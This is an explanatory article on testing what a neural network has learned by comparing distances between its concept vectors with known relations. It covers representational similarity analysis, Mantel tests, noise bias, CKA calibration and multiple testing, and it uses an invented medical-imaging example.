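# Relational consistency among learned concepts as a test of a model's world model

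## How the test works

Relational consistency testing checks what a trained neural network has learned. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that training adjusts using examples. As it turns an input into an output, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, in which researchers can often find a direction or pattern that represents a recognisable concept, such as "heart" or "femur". The test compares the distances between these patterns with known relations between the concepts, taken for example from a taxonomy, an atlas of the body or a diagram of causes. If two concepts are much closer together or farther apart than those relations imply, there may be a fault in what the network has learned.

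A more familiar kind of check examines concepts one at a time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares single neurons of an image classifier with a list of features that a person would expect for each class. For honeycomb, the list includes hexagonal cells, wax texture and dripping honey. Such a check can find a neuron that responds to something not on the list, but not a fault in which every concept is legitimate and the network relates two of them incorrectly.

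### Concept vectors

A network processes its input in layers of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces one number, its activation. The list of a layer's activations is the network's internal representation of the input at that stage. For a layer with a thousand units, this list can be treated as a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A concept vector is the direction or activity pattern in that space that represents one concept. Researchers have four common ways to obtain it.

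The simplest way to represent a concept such as "heart" is to run many pictures of hearts through the network, record one layer's activations for each picture, and compute the mean. Researchers often use the layer just before the output, whose activations *Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls the "neural feature vector". Averaging takes little computation, but the result reflects everything the pictures have in common, including the camera, the background and any text in the corner.

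A probe is a small separate function, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property people can name from the model's activations. A linear probe for "heart" has one weight per unit, and that list of weights serves as the concept vector. The vector depends on the comparison images, because training favours whatever separates hearts from them. A probe trained on hearts against femurs can therefore point in a different direction from one trained on hearts against lungs.

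A classifier's output weights can also serve as concept vectors. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits may have ten output neurons, one for each digit. The weights leading into the neuron for "7" form a vector in the activation space of the layer below, so the ten neurons give ten concept vectors and 45 pairs to compare. This method needs no further labelled data, but it covers only the network's output classes.

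Sparse autoencoders are used because a single neuron seldom represents a single thing. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes neurons as responding to several unrelated patterns, and features as sparse combinations of neurons, which lets a layer hold far more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a candidate concept vector, which someone has to label by looking at the inputs that activate it. According to the Kempner Institute, these features are nearly at right angles to one another. This is a problem for a test based on distances, because the distances are then so similar that their order depends on small differences.

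The four methods may disagree on the same concept, and so may two layers of the same network. Trying several combinations and reporting the best match makes the test much easier to pass, so researchers should choose the method and layer before they run the comparison.

### World models and spurious features

Researchers make the comparison to learn something about the network's world model. People use that term loosely, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out to give it an exact sense. One of their illustrations is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The living room is the world, W. The camera image is the input, X. The network turns X into internal activations, Z, and then into motor commands, Y. Suppose that a simple function g can read the robot's position on a floor plan, M, off the activations. The network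 then contains M as a world model if g gives the same answer as a simple description of the room itself:

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

Here w is a state of the room, α is the camera, f₁ is the network's computation up to Z, and φ maps the real room to the floor plan. In practice, the two sides only have to agree approximately.

The function g must be simple because a complicated enough one could extract almost anything. Li and colleagues usually assume g is linear, which makes it a probe. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input. It is *emergent* if no such function could read M from the output. This condition excludes cases like a network that must report the mood of a text, which will unsurprisingly represent mood. A world model is *causal* if M affects some aspect of the output.

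Testing for causality requires an intervention, in which researchers change an internal representation and observe the effect on the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network generated negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

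As a working definition, a world model is an internal representation, used by the model, of the state and structure of what the data are about. Distances between concept vectors give evidence about the structure, but they don't settle whether the network learned it in the strict sense or uses it. This limitation is greatest for language. Li and colleagues point out that co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear together, already contains a rough linear picture of geography and social structure, so a language model could get a passable map from word counts. They also allow for mixtures, such as a network trained on moves in the board game Othello that represents the board internally but still relies on brittle rules of thumb.

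A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. *Salient ImageNet* distinguishes core attributes, which are always part of what defines an object, from spurious ones, which tend to appear alongside it. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) uses three standard cases. Pictures of waterbirds tend to have water in the background, and those of landbirds tend to have land. In a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour correlates with sex. In a language task about whether one sentence contradicts another, two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence correlate with the answer. Watermarks are also spurious features for some image classifiers. Networks can learn even rare spurious patterns. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*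 (2022) found, in experiments on three datasets, that as few as one to three training examples could be enough.

When two unrelated concepts share such a feature, it can show up in the distance between their vectors. For example, two concept vectors of length one at right angles to each other have a cosine of 0. Suppose a stamp appears on both sets of images and adds the same third vector to each, also of length one and at right angles to both. The cosine then rises to 1/2, so the vectors are closer together even though the concepts themselves have not changed.

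### Where the idea comes from

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that relations among mental representations should correspond to relations among the objects they represent, even if no representation resembles its object. For example, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this correspondence second-order isomorphism. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys work in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning that compares systems in this way.

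Neuroscientists turned the idea into a procedure called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare computer models with brain recordings, but no one could say which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of a brain scanner. RSA instead computes a table of distances between activity patterns within the brain and another within the model, then compares the two tables. The method can also compare a model with a taxonomy, which has no units but can still be used to fill in a table of distances.

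Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team in the winter 2022 cohort of an AI alignment research programme, proposed the reverse approach of using relations to find a model's concepts. A researcher lists relations that some concepts satisfy, then searches the network for features that satisfy them too. Hänni's post offered a framework and cited earlier work that fitted it, but the team had not yet run the experiments it suggested. Burns and colleagues had searched language models for a feature whose value flips between a statement and its negation and is close to one extreme or the other. The feature they found correlated well with whether statements were true. In another precedent, researchers fitted a linear map to the word vectors of the language model BERT so that the squared distance between two words matched the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree.

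Relations alone may pick out the wrong feature. In the search for a truth feature, Hänni notes, one that only tracked whether the phrase ended in "Yes" or "No" satisfied the same constraints, so Burns and colleagues had to subtract it out beforehand. A consistency test gets its concept vectors from another method and uses the relations only as a check. The test becomes circular if a researcher has already used the relations to find the vectors, as with the syntax trees. Some agreement on the same sentences is then guaranteed, so the test needs new sentences.

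### The procedure

The researcher first chooses the concepts, the layer and the method for obtaining vectors. With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For each pair of vectors a and b, the usual measure of how far apart they lie is the cosine distance:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine distance between two concepts' vectors is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The distance matrix is a square table of these distances, with the concepts along both edges. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the basic version, which is symmetric and has zeros down its diagonal, so the entries on one side of the diagonal contain all the information.

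Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors, which can make it misleading when responses are weak. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem with correlation distance, which is the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's own mean. If two stimuli hardly affect the system, their patterns are mostly noise, and the distance between two noise patterns is about 1. They therefore look well separated even though nobody could tell them apart. If the network barely responds to a concept, the distances in that concept's row mean very little.

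Next the researcher fills in the same table from outside knowledge. This is the expected matrix. The two tables are rarely on the same scale, since three steps in a taxonomy do not translate into any particular cosine. For that reason Nili and colleagues recommend comparing only the order of the distances. One lists the pairs in the same sequence for both matrices, replaces each distance by its rank, with tied distances sharing the average of their ranks, and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. This is Spearman's correlation:

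$$\rho = \frac{\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)(s_k - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2 \sum_k (s_k - \bar s)^2}}$$

where r and s are the ranks of pair k in the two matrices and the bars mark averages. A value of 1 means the same order throughout, and 0 means no overall tendency to agree. The result is the whole-matrix score.

The researcher then needs to know whether a score that high could arise by chance. The Mantel test shuffles the concept labels of one matrix, moving rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation after each shuffle. Its p-value is the share of shuffles in which the correlation is at least as high as the real one. The test has to shuffle whole concepts because the entries are not independent, since one badly measured vector disturbs every distance in its row. Ecologists use the test widely, despite some known faults. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology*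 describes a version in which one matrix encodes a hypothesis, as the expected matrix does here. For instance, the matrix might have a 1 for two bacterial strains from the same habitat and a 0 for two from different habitats.

### Turning knowledge into distances

A taxonomy is the easiest case because it is a tree, and the distance between two concepts can be the number of branches on the path between them. Two kinds of whale are then closer together than a whale and an oak. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) start from a similar idea of what people expect a model to learn, and compare it with how an image classifier spreads its confidence. In one example, the classifier gives 0.58 to elephant, 0.23 to bear and 0.20 to mushroom. The bear is closer to the elephant in the tree of living things than the mushroom is. Counting branches loses direction and level. Every whale is a mammal but not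 every mammal is a whale, yet the table holds only one number for the pair. The count also treats every branch as equally long, whether it separates two breeds or two kingdoms.

For anatomy, the researcher can measure the centimetres between organs in an atlas, or draw a graph of which parts adjoin and count the steps between them. *The Neural Representational Space of Social Memory*, a brain-imaging study, shows how to turn such a graph into a table. It used 12 faces from two networks of acquaintances. One of its matrices treated connected faces as the most similar, unconnected faces in the same network as less similar, and faces from different networks as the least similar. An anatomical table built this way doesn't record why two parts are near each other. The heart touches the lungs and also exchanges blood with them, but a single distance can't distinguish these two relations. The table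 also omits left and right unless the researcher adds them.

Causal relations lose the most information when they are converted to distances. Counting the arrows between two variables in a causal diagram, the obvious way to measure distance, gives the same number in both directions, so it can't show that pneumonia causes fever and not the reverse. It also can't distinguish a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, from a fork, in which B causes both A and C, or a collision, in which A and C both cause B. All three give distances of 1, 1 and 2, and so the same expected matrix. Yet knowing A generally helps to predict C in the chain and the fork, while in the collision A and C can be entirely unrelated. A network that had confused these diagrams could still match the expected matrix perfectly.

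### A worked example

In an invented example, a network classifies medical images, and a researcher has concept vectors for the left lung, the right lung, the heart, the femur (thigh bone) and the tibia (shin bone). The expected distance is 1 between the two lungs and between the femur and the tibia, 2 between either lung and the heart, and 4 between anything in the chest and anything in the leg. The five concepts make ten pairs. A sound version of the network ranks the pairs in the order expected from anatomy, with no two pairs at exactly the same distance. In a second version, the heart and femur images carry the same marker in the corner, and the network has learned the marker, which makes heart and femur the third-closest pair.

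| Pair | Expected distance | Expected rank | Rank in sound model | Rank in flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left lung, right lung | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| femur, tibia | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| left lung, heart | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| right lung, heart | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| left lung, femur | 4 | 7.5 | 5 | 6 |
| right lung, femur | 4 | 7.5 | 6 | 7 |
| heart, femur | 4 | 7.5 | 7 | 3 |
| left lung, tibia | 4 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
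| right lung, tibia | 4 | 7.5 | 9 | 9 |
| heart, tibia | 4 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |

The average rank is 5.5. For the sound model, the numerator of Spearman's formula is 64 and the denominator is √(64 × 82.5), which gives 0.88. This is the highest score a model without ties could get, because the expected matrix has ties. For the flawed model, the numerator drops to 56 and the score to 0.77. Ties are a known problem in this kind of comparison, and van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a variant of Spearman's measure that averages over random ways of breaking them. It gives 0.78 and 0.68, so the gap between the models hardly changes.

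A researcher who saw 0.77 and nothing else would probably be pleased with it. The Mantel test gives no warning either. Five labels allow 120 arrangements, and four of these leave the expected matrix exactly as it was, because swapping the two lungs or the two leg bones makes no difference. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 4/120, or about 0.03, and both models reach that floor. (Five concepts are too few in any case. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for a label-shuffling test at seven, and their software insists on 20.)

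The fault is visible in the individual pairs. The heart and femur pair should rank 7.5 but ranks 3, a gap of 4.5, while no other pair in either model is off by more than 2.5. This is a pair-level mismatch, meaning that a single pair of concepts is much closer or farther apart in the model than expected. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to single scores in comparisons between vision models, where one number obscures how two representations agree, and breaks the agreement down concept by concept. The problem grows with more concepts. A hundred concepts produce 4,950 pairs, so one bad pair has almost no effect on the total. But some of those pairs will look odd by chance, so a researcher who inspects them all needs a rule for which ones count.

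It also helps to test a rival explanation with a second matrix. Nili and colleagues consider explaining *some* of the variation in a set of distances a very low bar for a hypothesis, and they urge researchers to compare several. In the example, a matrix that records only which concepts share the marker correlates at −0.17 with the sound model and at 0.29 with the flawed one. Ten pairs provide only weak evidence, but the result correctly points to the marker as the source of the flaw.

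### Passing and failing

Whatever the researcher counts as a pass, four outcomes are possible, since a sound or unsound model may pass or fail. The first model above is sound and passes with 0.88. A sound model can also fail because of a flaw in the test. The expected matrix may encode a relation that the task never required. For example, a network that sorts scans by tissue density places all bones together, wherever they are in the body. The concept vectors may also be poor. An average over heart images contains the corner marker even if later layers discard it and the diagnosis never depends on it.

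A flawed model may fail the test, and if the failure can be traced to a pair such as heart and femur, the researcher knows where to look next. But a flawed model may also pass, as the second network above does on its whole-matrix score. Another could pass because of a confound, a third factor that makes the matrices agree or disagree without the relation in question. If medical reports mention the lungs with the heart and the femur with the tibia, co-occurrence could put all five concepts in their proper order in a language model that has no usable knowledge of where anything in the body is.

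## Statistical errors in comparing distance matrices

The distances in the five-concept example were invented, so they contained no error. In a real network, the distances depend on which images the researcher chose, and the score also depends on how many layers and methods they tried. A whole-matrix score can therefore rise or fall without any difference in what the network has learned. Most of the known errors have a remedy, though some remedies are only partial.

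### Pairs that share a concept

An ordinary significance test for a correlation assumes that the data points are independent. The ten pairs here aren't independent because they come from only five concept vectors, so the test gives too small a p-value. For the sound model's score of 0.88, that p-value is below 0.001, whereas the Mantel test can't give one below about 0.03.

Evidence grows with the number of concepts, which rises much more slowly than the number of pairs. The Mantel test's lowest possible p-value drops quickly as concepts are added, since seven concepts already allow 5,040 arrangements. But taxonomies contain many interchangeable members, such as the two lungs, and each such set raises that minimum. A researcher with few concepts should calculate the minimum before running the test.

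### Concepts that come in families

Label shuffling can itself produce too many false positives when both quantities vary smoothly across space. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated, smoothly varying quantities, sampled both at the same 50 sites, and ran the Mantel test at the 5% level, which should give false positives in 5% of runs. For the smoothest maps, the rate was between 25% and 40%, and with 200 sites it reached 55%. In a more realistic case, they paired the real elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon with an unrelated simulated quantity as smooth as the local rate of infection with a parasitic worm. The false positive rate was 27.5%.

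The shuffle causes the problem. Neighbouring sites have similar values of both quantities, so small distances in one matrix tend to coincide with small distances in the other, and the broad patterns sometimes line up by chance. Shuffling the sites of one quantity removes its link with the other but also destroys its smoothness. The researcher then compares the real score with scores from scrambled maps, which vary much less than scores from two smooth, unrelated maps.

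Concepts in the same family tend to resemble each other, as nearby sites on a map do. Suppose we test whether an animal classifier has learned anything about diet. Animals in the same family tend to share both diet and appearance. With only a few families, diet and appearance can be correlated by chance, and a network that has learned only appearance will then seem to have learned about diet. The Mantel test will underestimate how often this happens.

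A plain comparison with a taxonomy is safer. Guillot and Rousset accept the simple Mantel test when one matrix represents fixed positions, such as places on a map or a tree, and the test is only for whether the other quantity varies with position. Quilodran, Currat and Montoya Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods*, also found no excess false positives when only one of the two variables had such structure.

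When both datasets vary smoothly over space, the shuffle should preserve that smoothness. Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially‐constrained permutation procedure*, developed a shuffle that does this, and it corrected the error rate in every scenario they simulated. They found that the ordinary test's error shrank with more samples, whereas Guillot and Rousset found that it grew, so a larger sample can't be relied on to fix the problem. The correction can matter in practice. *Unpacking lithic assemblage variability in the Early Upper Palaeolithic*, a study of stone tools from Iberia, reports a correlation of 0.35 between differences in tools and distance between sites. The correction raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.005 or 0.017, depending on a setting.

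Concepts have no map coordinates, but a researcher can restrict shuffling to concepts in the same family, or shuffle whole families. In the five-concept example, shuffling within the chest and within the leg leaves 12 arrangements, 4 of which change nothing, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.33. Five concepts are therefore too few to show that the network knows any anatomy beyond the difference between chest and leg. A crude expected matrix that records only whether two parts are in the same region also correlates with the sound model almost as well as the full matrix does (0.85 against 0.88).

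### Generalising to new concepts

A researcher who tests 30 animals usually wants to draw a conclusion about animals in general, so the choice of those 30 is another source of error. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, simulated the effect of ignoring this error. They built two models that predicted brain distances equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then simulated experiments on smaller samples of those stimuli. Tests that allowed only for differences between the people scanned often favored one model. The false positive rate rose with the number of people, reaching 60% with 40. Extra people make the averages more precise, but they all see the same chance selection of stimuli. Training extra copies of a network has the same limitation.

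Schütt and colleagues use a bootstrap to allow for the selection. For a consistency test, the researcher draws concepts at random from the list, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the old one. The researcher then drops the distances between a concept and its duplicates, recomputes the score, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the scores estimates how much the result would change with other concepts. In the simulations, this estimate was accurate from about 40 concepts upward. With fewer concepts it was too large, which makes the test conservative.

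A researcher with several trained copies of a network may want to generalise over both copies and concepts. Resampling both at once overstates the uncertainty, because measurement noise enters the result three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three bootstraps:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{copies}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{concepts}}\right) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

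Each of the two single bootstraps contains the noise once, so doubling their sum gives four times the noise. Subtracting the joint bootstrap, which contains the noise three times, leaves it in once.

### Noise and study design

Even when a network always gives the same output for the same image, a concept vector has noise in it, since another set of heart pictures would give a slightly different average. This noise makes distances too large. Suppose a layer has D units, and each unit's activation varies with variance σ² among images of one concept. If the researcher averages m images for concept x and k images for concept y, the expected squared distance between the two averages is

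$$E\,\lVert \hat{x} - \hat{y} \rVert^2 = \lVert x - y \rVert^2 + D\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

According to *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024), this bias should matter only to someone who interprets the relative sizes of distances or tests them against zero. That holds if every concept is equally noisy, because the bias then adds the same amount to every squared distance and their order stays the same. The order can change when concepts have different numbers of images. For example, suppose a model has 1,000 units, each with a variance of 1. Heart and lung have 50 images each and a true squared distance of 100. Heart and spleen are closer, at 60, but the spleen has only 10 images. The measured squared distances average 140 and 180, so the spleen looks farther from the heart than the lung does. Rare concepts will therefore tend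 to look isolated just because they have fewer images.

Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The researcher splits the images of each concept into two halves, A and B, and computes a vector from each half. Instead of squaring the difference between two concepts, the researcher multiplies the difference in one half by the difference in the other:

$$d^2_{cv}(x,y) = \sum_i (x_i^A - y_i^A)(x_i^B - y_i^B)$$

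A real difference between two concepts appears in both halves of the data, so it remains when the halves are multiplied. The noise in the two halves is independent, so its products average to zero. The estimated distance between two identical concepts therefore scatters evenly around 0 and is sometimes negative. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) recommends a version of this measure that also gives less weight to noisy units, after comparing measures on simulations and four brain-imaging datasets.

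Unbiased distance estimates have higher variance than biased ones. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) gives the increase as a factor of M/(M − 1) when the data are split into M independent parts, so the variance doubles with two parts but rises by only 11% with ten.

Cosine and correlation distances are harder to repair. Noise pulls correlations toward 0, and so pulls the distances toward 1. An earlier attempt at cross-validation divided by a quantity that could come out near zero or negative, which produced enormous or even imaginary distances. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, define the distance as a difference of correlations instead:

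$$d(x,y) = \frac{r(x^A,x^B) + r(y^A,y^B)}{2} - \frac{r(x^A,y^B) + r(x^B,y^A)}{2}$$

For example, if each concept's two halves correlate at 0.7 and the halves of different concepts at 0.5, the distance is 0.2. Two concepts that the network hardly responds to now get a distance near 0 instead of near 1. Caplette and Lippé warn that some bias remains because noise shrinks every correlation in the formula.

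They also offer a more precise variant that includes comparisons between different concepts within the same half. This variant requires the two concepts' noise to be independent within that half. Chest scans labelled both "heart" and "lung" would break that condition if they went into both averages, so the formula above is safer in that case.

The design of a study can also put a pattern into the distances. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, analysed brain scans from a task with 16 states, some of which tended to follow others. In one brain region, the distances fell into three groups that matched the structure of the task. When they ran random noise through the same analysis, the resulting structure explained 84% of the variance in the real distances, give or take 12 points.

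The pattern came from the regression that separates the responses to different states. If the table X records which state occurred when, the regression returns the true patterns plus an error term. Even when the noise has no structure and a variance of σ², the errors for different states have the covariance

$$\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$$

which depends on nothing but the timetable of the task. Concept vectors can have the same problem, with X recording which labels each image carries. If a researcher fits "heart" and "lung" together and the two labels correlate at 0.6 across the images, the errors in the two vectors correlate at −0.6, which pushes the concepts apart. Simple averages err in the other direction. Two averages that have half their images in common have errors that correlate at 0.5, so the concepts look too close.

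Choosing images in which the labels occur independently helps, as does computing distances between separate halves of the data. Cai and colleagues regard separate halves as a partial solution, and propose a statistical model that estimates the similarities directly from the raw recordings. Their model greatly reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it when the signal is very weak. Researchers can also adapt their demonstration as a simple check, by replacing the activations with random numbers, rerunning the whole analysis, and seeing whether the result still agrees with the expected matrix.

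### Width and depth

Larger networks can score higher merely because they are larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić examined this effect in comparisons between two networks in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if one learns from pictures and the other from text. Much of the evidence for it came from similarity scores that rose with model size.

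Width, meaning the number of units in a layer, inflates several of these scores. One of them is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear form adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. If the networks are unrelated, every true covariance is 0. The covariances in a finite sample still scatter around 0, and squares can't cancel out. With n inputs and layers of d₁ and d₂ standardised, uncorrelated units, the expected total is

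$$\frac{d_1 d_2}{n-1}$$

Two unrelated layers of random activations, both of width d, get a CKA score of roughly d/(n + d) on n inputs, which is about 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs. Width also inflates the score when the layers are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs and a fixed true similarity below 1, the linear CKA of their simulated layers approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

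Network depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. When the scores are due to chance, the highest is still above a typical one, and the expected gap can grow with the square root of log M, where M is the number of layer pairs. Two 2-layer networks have 4 pairs, while two 128-layer networks have 16,384.

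Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by finding out what chance alone would produce. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that a picture of a dog may end up paired with a caption about a bridge, and recompute the score. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. The threshold τ is the value that about 5% of the scores exceed, and the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

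where s is the observed score and s_max the highest possible one. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. If the researcher reports the best layer pair, each shuffle must apply to all the layers at once, and the researcher records the best score from each shuffle. Calibrating every pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result, as simulations confirmed.

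In simulations with unrelated networks, raw CKA scores rose with width and depth, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison on 1,024 image-text pairs, using 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. They correlated each similarity score with the language model's ability across these combinations.

| Similarity measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
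|---|---|---|
| CKA, linear | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after rotating one network onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row covers fewer models. The trend largely disappeared for measures that use the whole geometry, but remained for measures based only on whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. For these neighbour-based measures, the overlap expected by chance is only k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same pattern.

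After calibration, similarity remained significantly above chance for all 204 combinations on both kinds of measure, but most of the evidence that global similarity grows with ability disappeared. A version of CKA that responds only to very close points gave raw scores near 1.0, which fell to about zero after calibration. Across networks, inputs had similar neighbours but not similar distances to them. Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

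The effect on consistency tests is smaller than the CKA results might suggest. The paper's main argument implies that measures based on all the distances share the width problem, but in its simulations, RSA with Spearman's correlation stayed near zero for unrelated networks at every width. A correlation subtracts the average distance from each matrix, so a general rise in all distances doesn't affect it. Searching over layers is the greater danger for the whole-matrix score. A researcher who reports the best of 32 layers should shuffle the concept labels, apply the same shuffle to all 32, and keep the highest score each time.

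The result for neighbours also suggests adding a check to the test for whether each concept's nearest neighbour is the expected one. In the five-concept example, the flawed model scores a respectable 0.77, but the heart's nearest neighbour is the femur.

### Dominant dimensions

A few units with very large values can dominate the cosine distance between concepts. Suppose one unit in a layer of 1,000 has the value 50 for every concept, and the other 999 vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1. Two unrelated concepts should have a cosine near 0, but the large unit adds 2,500 to the numerator and raises the cosine to about 0.71, so all the concepts look similar. If the large unit is instead +50 for some concepts and −50 for others, it splits them into two tight groups, and the distance matrix mostly reflects that one unit.

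Correlation distance doesn't stop a few large units from dominating the comparison, because it subtracts the average over a vector's units, which a single large value hardly changes. Subtracting each unit's own average over the concepts removes a constant offset. If a unit varies widely, the researcher can also divide by its standard deviation, though this gives uninformative units as much weight as useful ones. A simpler check is to recompute the score without the few largest units. If it changes a lot, the original score depended more on those units than on the rest of the layer.

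If a feature dominates the distances because it is spread over many units, rescaling the units does not help. *Representation Biases* reports on a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, one easy and one hard. Features with similar roles in such a computation can account for very different shares of the variance in the network's activity. Distances mostly reflect the feature with the larger share, even if the other is just as important to the output. A network might therefore fail a consistency test on a relation it has learned well.

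### Similar inputs

Images of whales resemble each other, as do images of oaks, so a distance matrix computed from the raw images may already agree with a taxonomy. A network that only preserves this similarity will agree with it too, and the match is then weak evidence about what the network learned. Li and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of a learned world model.

Partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains after allowing for a third matrix. The researcher fills in this matrix with distances between the raw inputs, uses regression to predict both the model's distances and the expected ones from it, and correlates what the predictions leave over. The result follows from the three ordinary correlations:

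$$r_{me \cdot i} = \frac{r_{me} - r_{mi}\,r_{ei}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mi}^2)(1 - r_{ei}^2)}}$$

where m stands for the model, e for the expected matrix and i for the inputs. Suppose the model correlates at 0.5 with the taxonomy and 0.7 with the inputs, and the taxonomy correlates at 0.6 with the inputs. The partial correlation is only 0.14, so most of the apparent knowledge of the taxonomy was already in the pictures. Gröger and colleagues mention a related method by Cui and colleagues (2022), which uses regression to remove the effect of shared input statistics from RSA and CKA.

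Related species look alike because they are related, so adjusting for visual similarity can remove part of the relation under test. The adjustment can also leave some visual similarity behind, since a straight-line regression misses curved relationships. Guillot and Rousset tried the partial Mantel test on their smooth maps, with geographical distance as the third matrix, and false positives remained about as frequent as before. A partial correlation therefore still needs a shuffle that takes families into account.

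Adjusting for a third matrix can also hide the fault a researcher is looking for. In the five-concept example, adjusting for a matrix that records the shared corner marker raises the flawed model's score from 0.77 to 0.92, above the sound model's 0.88. The marker affects only the heart and femur pair, so the adjustment effectively removes that pair from the comparison. The high partial score supports the view that the marker explains the mismatch, but researchers should report the unadjusted score alongside it so that the fault remains visible.

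### Choices and multiple testing

The researcher chooses the concepts, the method for obtaining vectors, the layer, the distance and the expected matrix. Four methods, twelve layers, three distances and two versions of a taxonomy allow 288 analyses. If the network had no relation to the taxonomy, about 14 of them would still be significant at the 5% level on average. The remedy for a search over layers also works here. The researcher repeats all 288 analyses for every shuffle, keeps the best score from each shuffle, and compares the best real score with those scores. This only covers the analyses the researcher remembers to include.

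Label shuffling is unsuitable for finding individual mismatches because it simulates a network whose distances are unrelated to the expected matrix. Such a network has large mismatches everywhere, so a real fault would not stand out against them. To test whether a mismatch would persist in the same network with other images of the same concepts, the researcher can resample the images within each concept, recompute the distances, and check whether the pair's mismatch reliably exceeds some tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because no taxonomy predicts a network's distances exactly, so with enough images almost every pair would differ detectably from its expected value.

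Comparing every pair among a hundred concepts takes 4,950 tests. If every true mismatch were exactly at the edge of the tolerance, about 248 pairs would be flagged at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides that level by the number of tests, giving about 0.00001 per pair. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also causes the tests to miss many real faults.

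The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Gröger and colleagues applied across their model combinations, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the pairs it flags. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k out of m, that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and flags every pair up to that position. If 40 pairs pass, the fortieth p-value is at most 0.0004, and the researcher should expect no more than about two of the 40 to be false. The guarantee is weaker when tests depend on each other in complicated ways, as distances that share concepts may do. If most of the flagged pairs involve one concept, a poor vector for that concept is a likelier explanation than dozens of separate faults.

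A researcher can avoid much of this correction by writing down the analysis choices, and the result that would count as a failure, before looking at any distances. This is hard for an unfamiliar network, where nobody knows which layer is suitable. The researcher can instead explore with some of the concepts and run the final test on the others. Schütt and colleagues use such splits for models with adjustable parameters, and need at least six concepts because a group of two would give only one distance. Splitting 100 concepts into halves gives 1,225 pairs within each half but leaves the 2,500 pairs between the halves unused.

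### A procedure for a sound test

1. Choose at least 40 concepts if the conclusion is to cover others like them. Collect similar numbers of images for each, and avoid using the same image for two concepts.
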